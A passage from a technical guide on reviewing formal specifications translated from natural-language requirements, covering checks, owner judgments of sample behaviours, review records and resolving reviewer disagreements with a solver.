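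The automatic checks come first because they take little effort. If a formula is contradictory, the reviewers compare it with the sentence before anyone reruns the translator, since the sentence itself may be contradictory. The owner then judges a few behaviours without seeing the formula or knowing which behaviours it allows. "Should this be allowed?" is a better question than "Is this formula correct?", because people are more likely to simply approve when asked the second. Siu and colleagues similarly suggest asking people to choose among several specifications instead of judging one. The behaviours should include some in which the machine does something bad, because good examples can't reveal that a formula is too weak. After the owner has answered, the logician compares the formula with those answers and reads it in full.

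Reviewers should first check whatever many formulas share, because a wrong glossary entry or false background fact can spoil dozens of translations that each look fine alone. They should then prioritize formulas by how much harm an error could do and how likely an error is. Warning signs include separate translations that disagree, a formula that passed only after repair, and words like "until", "unless" and "within". Even a plain phrase such as "followed by" may need clarifying. Andresel and colleagues point out that in "every request is followed by a grant", the grant could come in the same step as the request, in the next step, or at any later time. Reviewers should also check a random sample of formulas without warning signs to learn how often those are wrong.

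The review record should contain the exact text of the requirement, the formula, the glossary and background facts, the version of the translator, and the result of each check. It should also list every behaviour the owner judged, with the answer and, where it was not obvious, the reason. Each answer expresses part of the intent formally, so a program can test any later version of the formula against all of them. If someone changes the requirement or the glossary, the approval lapses, but the team can reuse every answer the owner still stands by.

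Reviewers will sometimes disagree, as the people who graded Lean translations did in roughly one case in ten to one in four. A good way to settle a disagreement is to have each reviewer choose or write a formula, use a solver to find a behaviour on which the two formulas differ, and ask both reviewers about that behaviour. This is better than counting votes, since the majority may share a misreading. If the reviewers give the same answer, they want the same thing and one of them misread a formula. Otherwise, they disagree about what the machine should do, and studying the formula further won't help. Somebody with authority over the product then has to decide, and the author should rewrite the sentence to include the decision, for example "until the door is closed, however long that takes".

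The engineers can sometimes keep working while they wait. B is strictly stronger than A, so a design that satisfies B also satisfies A, and they can test the design against B first. If it passes, the disagreement does not affect this design. The controller that switches only the heater will fail B, so the engineers need the answer before they can say whether it is acceptable.
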